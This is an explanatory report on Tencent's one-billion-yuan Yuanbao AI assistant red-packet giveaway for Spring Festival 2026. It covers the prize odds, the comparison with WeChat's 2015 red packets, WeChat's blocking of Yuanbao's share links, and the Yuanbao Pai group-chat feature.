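# Tencent's one-billion-yuan Yuanbao red-packet giveaway for Spring Festival 2026

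## Why did Tencent give away one billion yuan through an AI app?

From 1 to 17 February 2026, the Chinese internet company Tencent gave 1 billion yuan in cash, about $144 million (CGTN, 2026), to users of its AI assistant, Yuanbao. Tencent sent the money as digital red packets in the run-up to Spring Festival, the Lunar New Year holiday. Its chairman, Pony Ma, hoped the giveaway would do for Yuanbao what a similar promotion in 2015 had done for the payment service inside WeChat, Tencent's messaging app. But on 18 November 2026, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said on an earnings call that Yuanbao had been less successful than the company first expected and that Tencent had substantially reduced its spending on the app, according to TechNode's *Tencent cuts Yuanbao spending after AI app falls short of expectations* (2026).

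### The red packets of 2014 and 2015

A red packet is a gift of cash, traditionally in a red envelope, that older people in China give to younger ones at Lunar New Year. WeChat launched its payment service in 2013 and added red packets to its chats for the 2014 holiday. The sender posted a packet of money in a chat, friends tapped on it, and an algorithm randomly decided how much each of them got, according to TechNode's *What drives China's fast growing mobile payment market* (2015). In a group, the money went to whoever tapped first. People kept checking WeChat so as not to miss a packet, according to *The red envelope war*, an account from the Swiss business school IMD.

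Tencent gained users' bank details. *Games, Memes, and Giveaways* (Chan and Segal, 2020) explained that people had to enter them to send a packet or move their winnings to a bank. More than 5 million people sent or grabbed packets between the evening of 30 January 2014 and four o'clock the next afternoon, according to EyeShenzhen (2026).

A year later Tencent went after a much larger audience by sponsoring the Spring Festival Gala, a New Year's Eve show with some 700 million viewers. It paid China Central Television $7.7 million, according to IMD. At certain moments in the broadcast, viewers shook their phones, and WeChat gave some of them a packet of random size. WeChat counted 11 billion shakes during the show, with a peak of 810 million a minute at 10:34 pm, and 120 million packets sent out (China Daily, 2015), or roughly one packet for every ninety shakes.

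The prizes came to 500 million yuan. Wu (2026), in *马化腾:希望元宝重现2015年微信红包时刻*, described this as cash from Tencent, but TechNode's *WeChat Payment clear winner in Tencent Alibaba digital lucky money war* (2015) reported at the time that it was a mix of cash and shopping coupons from businesses including JD.com, Huawei and Haier. Users' own gifts far outnumbered the prizes. They sent more than 1 billion packets that night, by WeChat's count, and in Tencent's *Q1 2015 Earnings Call Transcript* (2015) Lau put the total for the whole holiday at a record 3 billion.

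Some accounts exaggerate how many bank cards users linked to WeChat over the holiday. TechNode reported a rumour in February 2015 that users had linked some 200 million bank accounts, a figure WeChat denied having disclosed. The venture capital firm a16z later stated as fact that the gala had brought in the payment details of more than 200 million users. Tencent's own counts rule that out. In March 2015, Tencent reported that accounts with a linked card had passed 100 million across WeChat and its older messaging service QQ, and Shine's *Over 100m users pay through Tencent's WeChat and QQ* dated that total to the end of 2014. The total passed 200 million only in September 2015, according to Tencent's *Announcement of the Results for the Three and Nine Months* (2015). It therefore took about nine months to double, and the holiday was only part of that period.

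On the May call, Tencent's management told analysts that the red packets had meaningfully increased both the number of people linking cards and the activity in their accounts, and that linking kept growing after the holiday. China's mobile payments grew 140% year on year in the first quarter of 2015, a boost that iResearch, a research firm cited by TechNode, credited to the red-packet craze.

### Yuanbao and Doubao before the holiday

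WeChat had 1.4 billion monthly users by 2026, according to Stokel-Walker's TIME profile, *Tencent* (2026). Yuanbao was a far smaller business. Tencent launched it in May 2024 as a separate chatbot app. Its daily use rose tenfold after Tencent added a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company with a popular app of its own, according to Caixin Global's *China's AI App Developers Lure New Users With Digital Red Envelopes* (2026).

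Yuanbao's leading competitor was Doubao, from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok and its Chinese version, Douyin. Doubao had a head start, having launched in August 2023. TechNode's *ByteDance's Doubao reaches 100M DAU with minimal marketing spend* (2025) reported, citing people familiar with ByteDance's internal data, that Doubao had spent less on marketing to reach 100 million daily users than any other ByteDance product that had reached that number. Douyin and ByteDance's other platforms sent it users for free. Caixin Global's *How ByteDance Pulled Ahead in China's AI Race* (2026) also credited Doubao's video and voice features.

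Daily active users are the people who open an app on a given day, and monthly active users are those who open it at least once in a month. An app's monthly figure is normally well above its daily one, so it matters which one a company or newspaper reports. The research firm QuestMobile also published weekly figures, which Sun (2026) quoted in *Tencent's Pony Ma Finally Throws Down the Gauntlet in AI Battlefield*.

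| App | Active users | Counted over | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao | nearly 33 million | a month | September 2025 | Caixin Global |
| Yuanbao | 20.84 million | a week | 8–14 December 2025 | QuestMobile, in Sun |
| DeepSeek | 81.56 million | a week | 8–14 December 2025 | QuestMobile, in Sun |
| Doubao | 155 million | a week | 8–14 December 2025 | QuestMobile, in Sun |
| Doubao | 227 million | a month | December 2025 | Caixin Global |
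| Doubao | over 100 million | a day | December 2025 | ByteDance insiders, in TechNode |

The weekly figures are the safest comparison because one firm counted all three apps over the same days. By its count, Doubao had more than seven times as many users as Yuanbao. The monthly figures suggest a similar ratio, though they are three months apart. By these figures, about three times as many people opened Doubao on a single day in December as opened Yuanbao in all of September. QuestMobile's ranking covers stand-alone AI apps, so it probably misses people who came across Yuanbao's features inside Tencent's other products, of which Wu counted dozens. But Tencent chose to promote the stand-alone app.

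### What Pony Ma told his staff

Yuanbao announced the giveaway on 25 January 2026, and Ma addressed Tencent's employees the next day. Wu reported that Ma hoped the money would bring back the WeChat red-packet moment of eleven years earlier. In *春节红包大战,是互联网从流量博弈到AI智能生态的变革*, Qingshan (2026) reported that Ma also said Tencent would give the money it saved on marketing directly to users and let them enjoy grabbing red packets again. Qingshan added that Tencent also wanted to catch up with the leading assistants faster.

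Tencent could easily afford the experiment. It spent 18 billion yuan in 2025 on new AI products, a category in its accounts that includes Yuanbao and its own Hunyuan models, according to Dolphin Research's *Tencent (Trans): Sees clear opportunity to ramp up AI investment* (2026). Of that, 7 billion was spent in the last quarter, a rate at which 1 billion yuan was about two weeks' spending.

Ma admitted that Tencent had moved too slowly and that its AI infrastructure was weak, according to Sun (2026) in *Tencent to Roll out New AI-driven Social Feature for Its Yuanbao App*. He also called AI the only Tencent business that currently merited heavy investment. But he did not present all of the slowness as a mistake. "Tencent's style is to move forward steadily, step by step," he told staff, in Sun's translation. Zheng (2026), in *Tencent's Ma Praises Alibaba's Qwen Integration, Pulls Up ByteDance's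 Doubao Phone*, reported him saying that the AI in WeChat "appears relatively slow" because Tencent would not build one central entrance to AI there and would let users decide when and where to switch it on.

Because Tencent chose not to turn WeChat itself into an AI assistant, it needed another app to compete with Doubao, and Yuanbao was the one it had.

### Was Tencent defending WeChat?

Ma talked about repeating a success, but some observers thought he was also trying to prevent a loss. In *Big tech, Red packets and the race for AI user loyalty* (2026), Dao Insights called the campaign defensive. Tencent's strength depends on people's habit of opening WeChat, which could weaken if they began turning first to Doubao, or to the Qwen app from the e-commerce company Alibaba, when they wanted to solve a problem or get a task done.

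Alibaba, at least, seems to have had that in mind. Kyle Chan, who follows Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, told Michigan Public (2026) that Alibaba saw the AI model as the starting point for everything else people do online. WeChat had long been one for its users, who chat, pay and reach other services through it.

It is plausible that Tencent feared WeChat would lose its place, but this is an inference, because Ma did not say so in any of his reported remarks. In the same speech he attacked the "Doubao phone", a handset from ByteDance and the manufacturer ZTE whose assistant could operate other apps, including WeChat. He called its practice of recording users' screens and uploading the contents "extremely unsafe and irresponsible". WeChat had already restricted the phone's access, according to Sun. Ma may well have objected because of privacy, but an assistant that opens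 WeChat for the user also threatens WeChat's position as the app people open first.

Sun quoted a calmer view from the investor Zhu Xiaohu, who said that for twenty years Tencent had let others burn money on experiments, then caught up from fifth or sixth place once the market was clear. On this view, a big push from third place was normal for Tencent. Sun doubted that the method would work for AI, because a leader's users and data improve its model, and a better model draws more users. If Sun is right, each month of waiting made the gap harder to close.

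A defensive motive would also help explain why Tencent resumed cash giveaways. Wallstreetcn's *Yuanbao AI Spring Festival 1 billion red envelopes* (2026) noted that Tencent had stayed out of large subsidy contests for years. It returned to one when Yuanbao had about a seventh of the leading AI assistant's weekly users and rivals were preparing their own holiday offers.

### What the cash left behind

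The conditions of the 2015 promotion helped Tencent. TechNode reported at the time that winners had to link a bank card to withdraw their money from WeChat or to receive a packet above a certain size. Winners who left the money where it was had a balance to spend through WeChat. Either way, the next payment became easier. The card stayed linked after the holiday, and each new person with a working account gave friends and shopkeepers another reason to use the service.

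The game also gave people practice in using the product, because sending a red packet meant making a payment. People sent billions of red packets with their own money. WeChat already had 500 million monthly users at the end of 2014, so Tencent only had to persuade them to use one more function of the app.

Yuanbao's visitors in 2026 had to install a separate app. A few conversations with the chatbot could show people who had never used an AI assistant what one was good for, but this didn't commit them to Yuanbao. Doubao was also free, and a chatbot's answers don't improve when a user's friends install the same app. On the second day of the giveaway, Ma Jinnan (2026) warned in *Yuanbao Party Falls Short of Meeting Tencent's Great AI Expectations* that without a better product, the billion yuan might bring in only passers-by who "grab the red envelopes and leave".

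Tencent's idea for making them stay was Yuanbao Pai, group chats inside Yuanbao in which the AI takes part. Ma previewed it in his speech and described it as a formerly top-secret project. Wallstreetcn reported that members could ask the AI to sum up a conversation, keep track of their exercise or reading, or turn pictures into memes, and could invite friends from WeChat and QQ with a link. A group of friends might have kept people in Yuanbao much as a linked card had kept them in WeChat's payment service. But the feature was still in internal testing a week before the giveaway began. One tester told Sun that users had to call on the AI by name every time and that it tended to forget complex commands. It was also unclear why friends who already had a WeChat group would want a second one.

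The comparison with 2015 is a little unfair to Yuanbao in one respect, because Tencent kept subsidising the payment service after the televised gala. It continued to pay the banks' handling fees so that users could send each other money largely free of charge, and told shareholders that the cost was "a worthwhile investment for the future". The service reached 200 million accounts with linked cards after seven months of that support.

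## How did a user win money, and how much?

Users had to install or update Yuanbao to enter the 2026 giveaway, and they earned more draws by returning to the app and giving the AI tasks. In the 2015 promotion, viewers only had to shake their phones. Most of the 2026 draws paid very little. Tencent counted 3.6 billion of them, so even if they had paid out the whole billion yuan, the average would have been 0.28 yuan, or about 4 US cents.

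### From download to payout

Tencent opened registration in the last week of January, and users who signed up early got extra draws, Wallstreetcn reported. To receive anything, people had to download Yuanbao or update it to the latest version (Li, 2026, *Tencent tests AI social networking*). The minimum was version 2.55.0, according to *微信封禁自家“兄弟”红包，打的什么牌？* (2026), an article by the Chinese media outlet 刺猬公社. The campaign's slogan, quoted in the same article, means roughly "Go to Yuanbao, share a billion".

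The draws began at midnight on 1 February. 杨 (2026) reported in the *China Securities Journal* article *2026年春节红包大战打响* that users could collect a cash packet every day just by logging in, and could earn draws by doing tasks such as chatting with the AI. A draw could produce cash or, very rarely, a Xiaoma card worth 10,000 yuan. According to 刺猬公社, users could also earn up to thirty draws by forwarding links, one for each person who claimed a packet through them.

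Users claimed packets fastest just after midnight, when the new day's offers appeared, according to Deep News' *Tencent Reveals Data on 1 Billion Yuan Cash Red Packet Campaign*, an investor-feed summary of figures Tencent released on 17 February.

Winners could withdraw their money from Yuanbao straight to their WeChat balance, 杨 reported. The prize was easy to spend, but unlike the 2015 prizes, it gave winners no reason to return to the product Tencent was promoting.

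Tencent therefore had to benefit from what people did while trying to win. In a research note that 杨 quoted, analysts at the bank Citi thought the size of the subsidy mattered less than the routine, which forced people to practise using AI. They argued that users who came to depend on an assistant during seven to ten days of frequent use might stay after the holiday at a much higher rate than users of earlier internet products had. The rules suited that theory because they rewarded daily visits for more than two weeks and gave draws for using the AI. But people could pick whichever task was quickest, and someone who asks a chatbot a question to earn a draw may not care about the answer.

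### The different packets

Tencent began the giveaway with random cash packets, shared packets and Xiaoma cards, and announced another activity on 6 February. Its final figures, as reported by Deep News, cover the sixteen days up to midnight on 17 February, Lunar New Year's Day.

| Prize | Where a user got it | Tencent's count |
|---|---|---|
| Random cash packet | a draw on the campaign page | over 3.6 billion draws, including those that could win a Xiaoma card |
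| Xiaoma card | a draw on the campaign page | 100 announced, then 100 "new" cards on New Year's Eve |
| Shared packet | another user's link | over 210 million claims |
| Blessing packet | a word, answer or voice command given in Yuanbao | over 64 million unlocked |
| Surprise packet | a Yuanbao Pai group chat | over 11 million given out |

A shared packet held money for several people. More than 34 million people claimed money from these packets, about six times each on average, for a total of about 210 million claims. Friends emptied some 21 million of the packets, so those can't have held more than about ten portions each on average.

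Blessing packets were more like a party game. Because 2026 was a Year of the Horse, users unlocked some packets with words containing *ma*, the Chinese for "horse". For others they filled in blanks, recited poetry or answered questions on music, maths and physics. Some packets took voice commands, so people shouted "giddy-up" or sang "Tao Ma Gan", a pop song about a herder's lasso pole. Ma is also a surname, and users made up blessings from famous names. Deep News listed Ma Baoguo, a self-styled kung fu master, and Ma Yinglong, a brand of haemorrhoid ointment, among those that went viral.

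On 6 February, Tencent announced an activity that paid cash to users who interacted with a digital Yuanbao character, according to Deep News' *Tencent Unveils New Spring Festival Red Envelope Feature in Yuanbao App*. The singing and shouting may have been part of this activity, because users directed them at the assistant. If so, Tencent's closing figures combine it with older activities, since they give a single total for blessing packets over all sixteen days.

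### How many people won 10,000 yuan?

Tencent announced 100 Xiaoma ("little horse") cards worth 10,000 yuan each. Together they were worth 1 million yuan, a thousandth of the giveaway. If they were spread evenly over 3.6 billion draws, each draw had a 1 in 36 million chance of winning one.

Users found the cards at an uneven pace. An even pace would have been about one every four hours, but Deep News reported that the first appeared 44 seconds after the campaign began. Users made about 2,600 draws a second on average over the sixteen days, and at that rate the chance of finding a card so soon was only about 1 in 300. Either a great many people were drawing in the first minute, or Tencent had made the early odds better. On New Year's Eve, users claimed all 100 of the "new" Xiaoma cards within eight hours, or about one every five minutes. A person's odds that day may have been far better than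 a week earlier, depending on how many others were playing and whether the new cards came from the ordinary draw.

There must have been more than 100 cards in total, because someone had already found one on 1 February when Tencent released a hundred on New Year's Eve. The simplest explanation is that Tencent added a second batch, which would make 200. If the new cards were also worth 10,000 yuan, the top prizes totalled 2 million yuan, or 0.2% of the pot, and the average odds improved to 1 in 18 million.

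Some users may have won 10,000 yuan without a card. 杨 gave that sum as the largest single packet and listed the cards as one type of packet, which suggests that only cards were worth that much. But Wallstreetcn described packets of up to 10,000 yuan and mentioned the cards as an additional incentive. The difference matters little to the average user, because even a thousand more prizes of that size would have used only 1% of the money.

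### What was a draw worth?

The figure of 0.28 yuan is 1 billion yuan divided by 3.6 billion draws. The Xiaoma cards took too little of the pot to change it much. Because the average includes any draws that won nothing, it doesn't show how much a typical winning packet held. If every winning draw had paid 1 yuan, at most 28% of draws could have won, and at 10 yuan each, fewer than 3% could have.

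By the same arithmetic, a Yuanbao draw was worth more than a shake of the phone during the 2015 gala, up to six times as much before adjusting for inflation. The gala's prizes averaged less than 0.05 yuan for each of the 11 billion shakes. But a draw often required a task, whereas a shake took a second. Winning gala viewers got about 4 yuan per packet on average. There is no comparable figure for Yuanbao's main page because Tencent counted the draws there but not how many of them won.

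A draw was probably worth less than 0.28 yuan on average, since Tencent also gave money away outside the draw. Shared packets, blessing packets and the surprise packets in Yuanbao Pai add up to about 285 million payments. If these came from the same billion yuan and averaged 1 yuan each, 715 million yuan would be left for the draws, or 0.20 yuan per draw. If they averaged 2 yuan, a draw would be worth only 0.12 yuan. They can't have averaged much more than 3.50 yuan, because that would have used up the whole billion.

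Daily log-in packets would lower the average further, unless Tencent counted them as draws. So would any unclaimed prizes and any money that Tencent held back for New Year's Day, after the count ended. The average was therefore at most 0.28 yuan.

### What could one person take home?

The average winner received no more than about 29 yuan ($4). Tencent's closing figures don't include the total number of winners, but at least 34 million people got money from a shared packet, and one billion yuan divided among them is about 29 yuan each. The real average was probably lower, because other people presumably won through the draw alone. Some users must have won much more than others, because the packets were random and people played different amounts.

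Playing more often helped only a little. A hundred draws were worth at most 28 yuan on average and gave a user about a 1 in 360,000 chance of winning one of the original Xiaoma cards. A user could earn up to thirty extra draws, worth about 8 yuan in total, by forwarding links, but getting all thirty required thirty people to claim a packet.

Some users apparently swapped links. Ma passed on accounts of "mutual-aid groups", where people posted their links to avoid cluttering other chats. Deep News reported that "Have you exchanged yet?" became a popular phrase on social media. Both sides benefited, because the person who claimed got a packet and the person who had shared the link got a draw. Neither source mentions anyone selling claims for money. A buyer would have had little reason to pay, since the draw from each claim was worth at most 0.28 yuan on average.

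Tencent did not publish a full breakdown of the draws, but sharing probably accounted for only a small part. If each of the 210 million claims on shared packets earned the sender one draw, sharing produced less than 6% of the total. Users also completed more than 1 billion AI tasks in Yuanbao's "Create" section, which would make up another 28% at one draw per task.

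## How did the campaign spread through WeChat, and why did WeChat block its links?

The campaign spread through links that users posted in WeChat groups to earn extra draws. On 4 February 2026, the campaign's fourth day, WeChat stopped those links from opening inside its app, saying they were disturbing people. WeChat had banned rewards for sharing links since at least 2019. It is harder to explain why Tencent built its campaign around a reward that its own messaging app prohibited, and why WeChat took three days to act.

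ByteDance was the exclusive AI cloud partner of the 2026 Spring Festival Gala, so Tencent had no television audience this time. Ma Jinnan argued that Tencent didn't think competing for the broadcast was worth the cost, and relied instead on WeChat users' networks of friends and relatives.

### One more draw for each claim

According to 刺猬公社, a user who forwarded a packet earned one extra draw for each person who claimed money through the link, up to thirty. People needed the Yuanbao app to claim, so every link also advertised the download. The per-user limit did not cap the campaign as a whole, because everyone who claimed a packet could then forward links and earn up to thirty extra draws too.

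An example with invented numbers shows how fast such links can multiply. Suppose one user posts a link in four groups (family, colleagues, neighbours and old classmates) of fifty people each. Of these 200 or so people, two, or 1%, claim the money and decide to earn some draws themselves, so each posts a link in four groups. If the same share of people join in each time, the number of new sharers doubles at every step. After ten steps, 2,047 people have posted 8,188 links, which have appeared in members' chats about 400,000 times.

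The doubling can't last, because people's groups overlap and everyone eventually runs out of friends who haven't seen the offer. But the overlap makes crowding within each group worse. In a group of 31 people who all want their full thirty draws and have nowhere else to post, each person needs the other thirty to claim a portion. Tencent's totals imply that a shared packet held at most about ten portions on average, so each person has to post about three packets, and the group receives about 93 links. Together, its members earn 930 draws worth at most 260 yuan.

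Posting a link took the sender almost no effort, but everyone else in the group had to scroll past it. The messages read "[sender's name] sent you a cash red envelope". According to Ma Jinnan, they flooded work, neighbourhood, family and alumni groups within two days, and many groups expelled members for spamming. Huang (2026), in *Sticking to the principle of "not disturbing users"*, reported that the links had also overrun homeowners' groups and that some annoyed users had left their groups. Leaving a homeowners' group can mean missing neighbours' notices about the building.

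Some people expected WeChat to block the links. Ma Jinnan passed on a joke that WeChat's founder, Zhang Xiaolong, would soon shut down the promotion, which closely resembled those of Pinduoduo, a shopping app known for rewarding customers who recruit their friends.

The links seem to have attracted users before WeChat blocked them. 刺猬公社 reported that by 4 February, Yuanbao had topped the free chart in Apple's App Store for four days in a row, after a long period between fifth and tenth place. The links don't account for all of that rise, because the cash was also in the news and people could enter without an invitation. Tencent's total of 210 million claims on shared packets doesn't show how much the links contributed, because it covers all sixteen days and doesn't separate claims made before the block from those made after.

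### WeChat's rule on induced sharing

WeChat's rules for links to outside pages forbid what it calls induced sharing, which 刺猬公社 described, in translation, as using benefits "to induce users to share and spread" content. Yuanbao gave users a draw in a cash lottery when their sharing led to a claim. That draw is a benefit, so it is hard to see how the campaign could have complied with the rule as 刺猬公社 described it.

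The rule dated back to at least 18 October 2019, when WeChat banned external links that required users to get clicks from their contacts (TechNode, 2019). Many companies relied on such links because other ways of winning new users were expensive. But WeChat users who replied to a post on the microblogging site Weibo overwhelmingly welcomed the ban, complaining of more and more unsolicited messages.

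In *An in-depth look at WeChat's new rules on incentivized sharing*, Graziani (2019) called the policy WeChat's strictest to date. The policy also banned both rewards for downloading apps and shared links that contained a user's name and profile picture. If those clauses were still in force in 2026, Yuanbao's campaign came close to breaking them too, since people had to install the app to get money and the messages named the sender.

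WeChat also enforced the ban against companies that posed little threat to Tencent. The South China Morning Post's *Tencent’s WeChat blocks learning apps from incentivising users to spam* reported that WeChat had named two English-learning apps, Liulishuo and Mint Reading, among those breaking its rules. They had offered gifts and tuition rewards to people who posted links on Moments, WeChat's social feed. WeChat warned that it would shut down repeat offenders' accounts.

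### An unconfirmed argument for an exception

Tencent may have considered leaving Yuanbao's links unblocked. On 2 February, the Chinese news outlet The Paper reported on an internal Tencent letter about the campaign, which Huang later quoted at length. 刺猬公社 treated the report as unconfirmed, so the letter is only tentative evidence of what Tencent's staff thought.

According to the quoted text, the campaign was acceptable because users could claim a free basic packet without first collecting cards or getting help from friends, steps that many Chinese promotions require. The letter's preliminary judgment was that this made the campaign "fundamentally different" from the malicious marketing that WeChat opposed. It added that the same principle applied to other companies' software and promotions.

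The argument applies only to recipients, who could claim a basic packet without forwarding anything. But senders, who filled groups with links, earned a reward for every claim.

The passages Huang quoted from the letter don't name its writer, but they mention "the platform", WeChat's rules for external links, and talks with legal, public relations and business teams. This suggests that the writer was responsible for enforcing WeChat's rules. If so, and if the letter is genuine, WeChat reversed its position within two days. That would explain the delay better than nobody there having noticed the links.

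### The morning of 4 February

Huang reported that winners could first withdraw their money on 4 February. That morning, people who tapped a Yuanbao link in WeChat got a warning that the page contained content that "induces sharing, following, and other inducement behaviors". They could still claim a packet by copying the link into a browser.

At 10:26, WeChat said in a statement that users had complained about Yuanbao, according to 刺猬公社. It did not say how many. The statement said Yuanbao's promotion used tasks and red packets to induce users to share links frequently in WeChat groups, which disrupted order on the platform, spoiled people's experience and amounted to harassment. WeChat said it had reviewed the links that broke its rules and restricted them from opening directly in WeChat, with immediate effect.

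WeChat presented its decision to block Yuanbao's links as part of a wider holiday clean-up. According to Huang, it had recently issued a notice against violations by third parties because excessive marketing and induced sharing had surged around Spring Festival. The term "third parties" put Yuanbao in the same category as any outside company.

Ten to twenty minutes later, Yuanbao replied on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network. It said it was "urgently optimizing and adjusting its sharing mechanism" and would launch the changes as soon as possible, as translated in iTiger's *Tencent Wrongly Accused! Users Mistake Yuanbao for Insurance Platform, Demand Refunds*. Yuanbao did not dispute the decision or repeat the argument about free packets.

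iTiger also mentioned a meme with the caption "When I go crazy, I'll even hit myself". Many users were simply puzzled. 刺猬公社 quoted people asking whether WeChat and Yuanbao didn't belong to the same company.

### From links to passphrases

Yuanbao replaced its links with passphrases that same day, according to DoNews (2026), a Chinese technology news site. GMT8 Press called the new format "password red packets". A passphrase is a line of text that the sender posts in a chat. The recipient copies it and opens Yuanbao to claim the money. Chinese companies use passphrases where links are blocked, because they are ordinary text with no web page for the messaging app to block.

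The extra steps can make a large difference to a promotion that spreads from friend to friend. In the example above, each person who shared a link brought in two more. If copying the text put off half of those newcomers, each person would bring in only one, and the number of new sharers would stop growing. If it put off more than half, the chain would die out. Users who already had Yuanbao probably found passphrases a minor nuisance, but people who had never installed it, whom Tencent most wanted to reach, also had to download the app.

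The new format made sharing harder but did not necessarily remove the reason to share. If Yuanbao still gave one draw per claim, people had as much to gain from posting passphrases as from posting links, and passphrases could fill a group chat just as easily. WeChat had complained about the frequent messages, which a change of format alone would not stop.

Some less reliable websites also reported that, from about 10 February, users could trigger red packets by sending the word "Yuanbao" in a WeChat chat. Tencent does not appear to have confirmed this. If the reports are right, WeChat gave Yuanbao a place inside its chats only days after restricting its links.

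### What happened to rivals' links

DoNews reported that WeChat blocked red-packet links from Baidu's AI assistant, Wenxin, on the same day it blocked Yuanbao's and for the same reason. Baidu, best known for its search engine, was running its own cash giveaway over the holiday.

That week, WeChat blocked sharing links from Alibaba's Qwen app, known in Chinese as Qianwen, and later stopped people from copying its passphrases out of chats, according to Particle.news' *Qianwen Extends Festival Giveaway to Feb. 28, Expands to Hema and Tmall*. Tencent said it was enforcing its rules equally.

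The restriction on copying went further than the first block on Yuanbao. Users can get around a blocked link by pasting it into a browser or switching to a passphrase, but if they can't copy the passphrase either, they have to type it out or find the promotion some other way. Whether Tencent was even-handed therefore depends largely on whether WeChat also stopped people from copying Yuanbao's passphrases. The reports of Yuanbao's switch to passphrases don't mention such a restriction, but they date from 4 and 5 February, just after the new format appeared.

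Yuanbao also had longer than Alibaba to spread its links on WeChat before they were blocked. Its links worked for the first three days of its giveaway, when the offer was new. On 5 February, 刺猬公社 still described Alibaba's handouts as upcoming. By the time they began, WeChat had already set a precedent by blocking Yuanbao's links and had no reason to delay blocking Alibaba's. Even if WeChat applied the same rule to both companies, Tencent's app benefited more from its links.

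### Why did WeChat act against its own company?

Tencent's division into business groups helps explain the episode. WeChat belongs to the Weixin Group (WXG), while Yuanbao belonged to the Cloud and Smart Industries Group (CSIG), according to 刺猬公社. Yuanbao's managers needed new users before the holiday ended, but nearly everyone in China already used WeChat, so annoying them could only hurt it.

Huang wrote that the block could be seen as a power struggle within a wealthy family, while iTiger rejected talk of internal strife and called the decision self-regulation. The public evidence fits iTiger's reading better. Both sides were calm, Yuanbao gave way within minutes, and the reported letter describes teams consulting one another. Pony Ma had also told the whole company nine days earlier that he had high hopes for the giveaway. WeChat's managers are unlikely to have cut off the giveaway's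 main route to new users without his knowledge, though no one has published an account of how they decided.

A more suspicious explanation is that Tencent restricted Yuanbao so it could restrict its competitors. WeChat had blocked rivals' links before, which gave people reason to suspect this. Users once found that their contacts couldn't see links shared from Haokan, Baidu's short-video app, and South China Morning Post's *WeChat blocks sharing of short videos from a Baidu app* described WeChat as a means for Tencent to battle its rivals. China's technology regulator later told internet companies to stop blocking each other's links. The Star's *Tencent opens WeChat to rivals’ links as China app walls crumble* (2021) reported that on 17 September 2021, WeChat began letting users open links to rivals' content for the first time in years.

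After that order, Tencent needed a better reason than competition to block a competitor's links. Induced sharing was such a reason, but it would have looked like a pretext if WeChat had left Yuanbao's links alone. Huang similarly argued that an exception for Yuanbao would have destroyed the trust WeChat had built by policing other companies' links. Blocking Yuanbao therefore made the blocks on Baidu and Alibaba easier to defend.

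That benefit doesn't prove that Tencent planned it. Before the AI giveaways, WeChat had also blocked links to DingTalk, Alibaba's office app, and to Pengyou, a social network owned by Tencent. KrASIA's *WeChat offers explanation for blocking links to DingTalk* reported that WeChat cited the risk of leaking personal information in both cases. For this to have been an earlier use of the same pretext, as a sceptic could argue, Tencent would have to be willing to damage its own products repeatedly to look impartial, including one on which it was spending a billion yuan in 2026.

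WeChat has also kept applying its link rules where Tencent had no obvious competitor to hurt. National Business Daily (2026) reported that in July 2026, after users complained, WeChat announced action against misleading pop-up advertisements on pages where drivers pay for parking. That case concerned deceptive advertising and hidden close buttons, so it is only weak evidence of how WeChat handles induced sharing.

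WeChat most likely blocked the links for the reason it gave, which was that Yuanbao's campaign broke an old rule on a huge scale and people complained. Tencent's business groups are separate, which helps explain how it could launch a promotion that conflicted with WeChat's rules. It is still reasonable to suspect that WeChat was targeting a competitor in Qwen's case, where it went beyond blocking links. If WeChat let people keep copying Yuanbao's passphrases while it disabled Qwen's, then Tencent's claim to enforce its rules equally was false for at least part of the holiday.

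### Which of WeChat's advantages did Yuanbao keep?

The block applied to links in chats. Yuanbao stayed connected to WeChat's payment service, so winners could still move their money to a WeChat balance. Huang warned that people who had been using the links would now have to withdraw through a browser, which was less convenient but put the money in the same account.

After WeChat blocked the links, Yuanbao had a less direct way to reach people's contacts, though users could still send passphrases to everyone they knew on WeChat. WeChat said it was restricting the links that broke its rules, so ordinary invitations to Yuanbao Pai's group chats should have been unaffected. Yuanbao never had the contacts itself and depended on users' willingness to message friends on its behalf. By 4 February, many of those friends were tired of the messages.

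The block removed Yuanbao's direct route from WeChat chats to its red packets, which is why Huang called it a heavy blow. 刺猬公社 was less pessimistic, pointing to the downloads the campaign had already won. Both can be right, since Yuanbao had the route during the busiest days of the launch but lost it with almost two weeks of the giveaway left. The loss also undermined the comparison with 2015, when people sent, opened and spent red packets without leaving WeChat. Yuanbao's users now had to copy a line of text and leave the app.

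WeChat later opened its chats to Yuanbao in another way. In May 2026 it added a feature that let users forward a group's messages to the assistant, which summarised what they had missed and could turn the discussion into an expenses table or a travel plan, DoNews reported. This gave people a practical reason to go from WeChat to Yuanbao without having to post anything in the group.

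## What did people do in Yuanbao during the giveaway, and how well did it cope?

Between draws, people used Yuanbao to make New Year pictures and greetings, ask questions, and chat in groups with the AI. Tencent counted more than 1 billion AI tasks by the end of the giveaway, but it gave people draws for using the AI, so the total is weak evidence that they liked the product. The app had a brief disruption near the start, and on New Year's Eve it put an obscene insult on a greeting picture a man had asked it to make.

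### Pictures, greetings and questions

Tencent made picture-making a prominent part of the campaign. By 6 February, Yuanbao's "Create" section offered more than 400 Spring Festival templates, Deep News reported. The templates let people who had never used an AI image tool start from a ready-made idea instead of describing the whole picture. The app had also just added Hunyuan Image-to-Image 3.0, a Tencent model that reworks an existing picture.

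Many of the users' favourites were about getting rich. "Money Full Bag" was popular with every age group, according to Deep News' summary of Tencent's closing figures. It was followed by a horse-themed version of the character *fu* ("good fortune"), which families hang on their doors at New Year, and "This User is Getting Rich". Users under 20 liked tools for making fanciful pictures and sent each other memes as greetings. People aged 30 to 40 preferred a template for holiday posts on social media.

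Yuanbao also answered questions, including ones about travel. On 13 February, the travel agency Tongcheng connected its content to the assistant. People who asked about a trip could then tap from the answer to Tongcheng's mini-program, a small app that opens without installation, and book there, DoNews reported.

### How Yuanbao Pai worked

Yuanbao Pai, which some English reports call Yuanbao Party or Yuanbao Groups, brought the assistant into group chats. In *Tencent tests group-based AI social feature for Yuanbao assistant*, Lu contrasted this shared space with the usual one-on-one chatbot. Li compared the AI to a group secretary who reminds members of their tasks.

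Tencent had a commercial reason to try this. TechNode's *AI gets social in China* (2026) noted that AI apps were struggling to keep users and had limited uses.

Tencent began testing the feature with a limited number of invited users on 26 January, deliberately choosing the twelfth anniversary of WeChat's red packets, according to Li, who expected a public release after Spring Festival. Less than a week later, on 1 February, Tencent opened a public beta on the same day the draws began, DoNews reported.

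The public version connected to Tencent Video and QQ Music, so members could watch videos or listen to music together while they chatted. From 14 to 16 February, they could also watch the NBA All-Star events live in high definition and ask Yuanbao questions during the broadcast. A live game gives friends a reason to gather at a set time, and they may well have questions about the players or the rules. But the broadcasts came in the last days of the giveaway, and 16 February was New Year's Eve, when many people were busy with their families.

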